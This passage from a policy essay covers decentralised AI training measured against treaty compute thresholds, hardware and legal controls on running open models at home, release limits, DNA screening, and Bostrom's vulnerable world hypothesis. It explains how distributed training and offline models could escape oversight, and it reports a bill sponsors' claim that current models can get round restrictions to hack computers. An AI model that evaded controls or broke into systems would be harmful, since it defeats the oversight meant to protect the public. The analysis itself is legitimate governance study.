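Sharing once every 500 steps cuts the traffic by a factor of 500, but the machines' copies of the model drift apart in the meantime. With eight machines, this wastes the equivalent of a third of the computation. Epoch AI estimates that 10,000 machines might need six times as much computation as a data centre to get the same result. DiLoCo also requires each machine to hold the whole model. The company Pluralis splits the model between machines instead, so graphics cards with little memory can take part, and has trained a model with 7.5 billion parameters on a volunteer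 network.

The company Prime Intellect used DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, a model with ten billion parameters, on a trillion tokens. This took 6 × 10²² FLOP, six times the treaty's monitoring threshold. The machines worked for 38 minutes at a time, then spent seven minutes sharing their changes to the model. Each had eight H100s, half the treaty's limit, so none would have had to move to a monitored facility. But the machines were in data centres in several countries, and hardly anyone has eight H100s at home.

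The largest network that Epoch AI found in December 2025, Templar, ran at about 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP a second, which would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 13 days. Matching it would take more than 11,000 gaming cards. Folding@home, which uses volunteers' spare computing power to simulate proteins, peaked higher, at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP a second. If its members had been training a model with no loss of efficiency, they would have crossed the treaty's ban threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP in five days.

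The assumption of isolated machines therefore fails at the treaty's thresholds, though it still holds for the most advanced models. The largest models trained over the internet had used about a thousandth of the computation used to train xAI's Grok 4. The computation used in internet training runs was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with about fivefold for the largest training runs overall. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that these networks will attract enough hardware to do so this decade.

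*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a workshop paper, distinguishes companies that link their own data centres from communities that train models over the internet with no central control. Communities are harder to regulate than linked data centres, which are still large buildings with few owners. But a community needs software, volunteers and often a way to pay them, and a government could act against whoever organises these without requiring locks in PCs. Internet providers might also notice home contributors without such locks, because a machine that uploads at 60 million bits a second for seven minutes in every 45 sends about 100 gigabytes a day.

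Some kinds of post-training would be harder to spot. In INTELLECT-2, more than 800 machines ran an existing model to produce attempts at problems, and a smaller group trained the model on the attempts that scored well. Most of the contributors did only inference, so even chips that could perfectly distinguish training from inference would have let them continue.

### Stopping a model that people already have

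Limiting the training of new models would not remove the models that already exist. Gemma 4 31B, for example, fits on a cheap memory stick and works without an internet connection. A government that wanted to stop people from running a model like this would have to control inference on those people's machines, and it could try to do so in several ways.

Locked-down hardware could restrict a personal computer to approved AI models. The computer would check a model's signature before loading it, as secure boot does with a kernel. But a model is a file of numbers, and an owner could rename it, rearrange it or hide it in a spreadsheet so that the computer might not recognize it. The computer would therefore also have to block any unapproved program that could multiply matrices, and any interpreter that could run such a program. Owners could no longer run kernels they had built themselves, since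 those could skip the check. A hospital that had trained a model on its own scans would have to submit it for approval, as would a student who had made one to sort photographs.

Workload detection could in principle restrict AI without affecting other programs. A model that is writing an answer reads many gigabytes of parameters for every token, dozens of times a second, and a chip might be able to recognise this pattern. But Gargiulo and Kulp did not record that stage of inference. Even a low error rate would produce many errors across millions of homes, and a detector that made no errors would still interrupt the games, photo editors and browsers that contain small models.

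Licensed chips would not have to recognise AI, but if home processors contained Petrie's off-switch, the government would decide who may own a fast computer. A less strict version would limit memory bandwidth for people without a licence, but the limit would have to be very low. By the speed formula, keeping Gemma 4 31B below one token a second would mean limiting a computer to less than 15.5 gigabytes a second, slightly slower than a Raspberry Pi 5. At about that limit, the owner could still get a 500-word answer in about 12 minutes, and the smallest Gemma model would produce ten tokens a second.

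| Control | What the computer has to do | What else it would stop |
|---|---|---|
| Approved models only | Refuse unsigned models and any program that could load one | Private models, home-made programs and most interpreters |
| Workload detection | Watch its own activity and halt anything that looks like a language model | Games and photo software with built-in AI, and some simulations |
| Licensed chips | Stop or slow down without a valid licence | Everything, for owners who have no licence |

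Excluding unlocked machines from online services would not stop a model that runs offline. Any of these controls would require a ban on selling unlocked computers, and still would not cover the billion or more that people already own.

### Laws against having the file

A legislature can also ban a file rather than restrict the computer. Many countries have punished possession of child abuse images for decades without locking down people's PCs. Britain's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, extended this approach to AI with an offence of possessing an image generator made or adapted to produce such images, punishable by up to five years in prison. In the United States, Senator Josh Hawley proposed in January 2025 to ban imports of AI technology developed in China. Critics pointed out that the ban could apply to anyone who downloaded a Chinese model.

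The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, appears to go further. Their early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, mentions only people who "develop or deploy" superintelligent systems. But *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article in the libertarian magazine Reason, reports that the bill's text also forbids anyone from possessing a system with even one "precursor" trait. The text defines a precursor as a characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six, the first of which is the ability to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it.

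On that reading, the bill covers private possession, so a person could break it by keeping a capable open model at home, even without training anything or letting anyone else use it. Whether a particular model counts would depend on how a court interpreted "automate" and "greatly accelerate". The sponsors said today's models can automate research to build smarter AI and can get round restrictions to hack into computers, which is another listed trait. They were probably thinking of the leading closed models, but if the best open ones are only four months behind, a prosecutor could soon make the same claim about them.

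The bill's temporary pause on development is easier to apply. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that it covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, which would exclude most models that fit on a gaming card. The ban on possession depends on what a system can do, so being small does not exempt a model. Reason also reports that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that sentences could reach 20 years in some cases.

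The bill was unlikely to pass when its sponsors introduced it, and it lapses when this Congress ends in January 2027. Casar has since called for a "skinny bill" in the next Congress against AI that builds better AI. It is not yet clear whether the new bill would cover possession.

A law like this would ban one kind of file but leave general-purpose computers legal. Police would find offenders the way they find people with illegal images, through tips, online traffic and seized machines. This deters most people who have something to lose. It works less well against someone who downloaded a model before the law passed and runs it offline. A government that could not tolerate even a few such people would come under pressure to inspect everyone's computer.

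### Controls outside the computer

A government can avoid that problem if a dangerous model never becomes public. It could require developers to test a model before publishing its parameters, and forbid publication if the model gave substantial help with, say, a biological weapon. The rule would apply to a few dozen organisations instead of a billion owners, but one mistake would be permanent. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and somebody posted it publicly within about a week. The rule would also have to be international. GLM and Kimi are Chinese, so if only the United States had the rule, Americans could still download models from abroad.

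Developers may be able to publish a model that lacks the dangerous knowledge. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters after removing documents about dangerous biology from the training text. The models still lacked most of that knowledge after further training on 300 million tokens about the subject. By the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, an RTX 5090 could repeat that further training in under two days, so a determined owner with enough text could train for much longer. The models could also use dangerous information that someone typed into the prompt. Filtering is a real obstacle, but only for subjects where a developer can identify the dangerous text and leave it out without ruining the model. This would be hard for hacking, which uses the same knowledge as ordinary programming.

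Safeguards can also apply when someone tries to turn a model's answer into a harmful act. A person who has instructions for a virus still needs its DNA, and many companies that make DNA to order check both the customer and the sequence. Researchers led by Microsoft reported in 2025 that AI tools could rewrite the genes for toxins so that screening software missed many of them. After updates, the software caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. These checks work equally well whether the instructions came from a gaming PC, a data centre or a library. They fail if a supplier skips them or if the buyer has a benchtop machine that makes DNA, which is a good reason to build controls into those machines.

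The equivalent for hacking is to repair the software under attack, and defenders can use the best closed models to look for flaws months before anyone can do so on a home machine. Some harms have no such point at which to intervene. A person can make abusive images at home without buying anything or contacting anyone, which is presumably why Britain chose a possession offence.

Liability makes whoever caused the harm pay for it. It works best against companies, which have assets to lose. A developer that might have to pay for the misuse of a published model would test it more carefully, or not publish it. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have let the state sue the developers of very large models over certain catastrophes, but the governor vetoed it. Even that bill's shutdown requirement covered only the copies that developers still controlled. Liability does little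 to deter a home user who has few assets or expects to die in the attack, and no defendant could pay for the damage caused by a pandemic.

Of these measures, DNA screening and software repairs look the most worthwhile, because they also protect against people who don't use AI. Release limits are the only one that could keep a catastrophic model off home computers without controlling the computers, so a government that feared such a model would need them in place before its release.

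### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Suppose these measures failed, and anyone with a gaming PC could kill millions of people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered this kind of situation in a 2019 paper, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, where he asked what would have happened if physics had allowed people to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Most people would never have made one, but a few would have, and cities could not have survived.

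The hypothesis is that some level of technology would almost certainly devastate civilisation as it is now organised. Bostrom defines devastation as a disaster at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or the loss of half of global economic output for more than a decade. Civilisation is exposed because governments can't reliably prevent individuals from committing crimes, states can't reliably cooperate, and among billions of people, some always want to cause destruction.

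A rough calculation shows why this could justify very intrusive control. If one in ten million of a billion PC owners wanted to use such a model, there would be 100 of them. A system that independently stopped each with 99% probability would still let at least one through 63% of the time, because 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63. To reduce that risk to 1%, it would have to stop each with about 99.99% probability. A computer that runs only approved programs is a small sacrifice compared with the destruction of several cities, or with the society Bostrom imagined, in which AI monitors everyone through wearable cameras and microphones. Anyone who accepts the premise but still puts the right to run a home-made kernel first has to explain why that right is worth so many lives.

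The premise is very demanding, though. The model would have to supply what attackers lack today, which often includes laboratory skill and materials as well as instructions. Defenders, who would have better models, would have to find no less intrusive way to stop the attacks. Neither is impossible, and biology is the most worrying case because a vaccine takes much longer to distribute than a file.

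The same calculation also counts against locking computers. Even a lock that stopped 99% of attackers would not be enough. A ban on new unlocked machines would stop far fewer, because old ones would keep working for many years and the people most determined to cause a catastrophe would be the most willing to buy them. A government that took the danger seriously would probably have to collect existing computers or monitor their owners, which is far more intrusive than making PCs slightly less convenient.

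Whoever held the keys to every computer could also decide what everyone may read, write and run. Bostrom acknowledged the danger of tyranny, did not recommend building the surveillance system, and warned that even having one ready creates a risk that somebody will use it. Someone who thinks permanent tyranny is about as likely and as bad as the catastrophe has little reason to accept locked-down hardware.

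Timing makes the decision harder, because locks would have to be in most homes years before anyone had seen the model that justified them. A dangerous ability would probably appear first in a closed model and reach models that run on gaming cards between six months and two years later. In that time governments could restrict the release of similar models, tighten DNA screening and repair a good deal of software, but they could not replace a billion PCs. A government could ask manufacturers to build dormant locks into new processors now and promise to activate them only in an emergency. That would solve the timing problem, but every owner would then depend on that promise and on how each later government defined an emergency.
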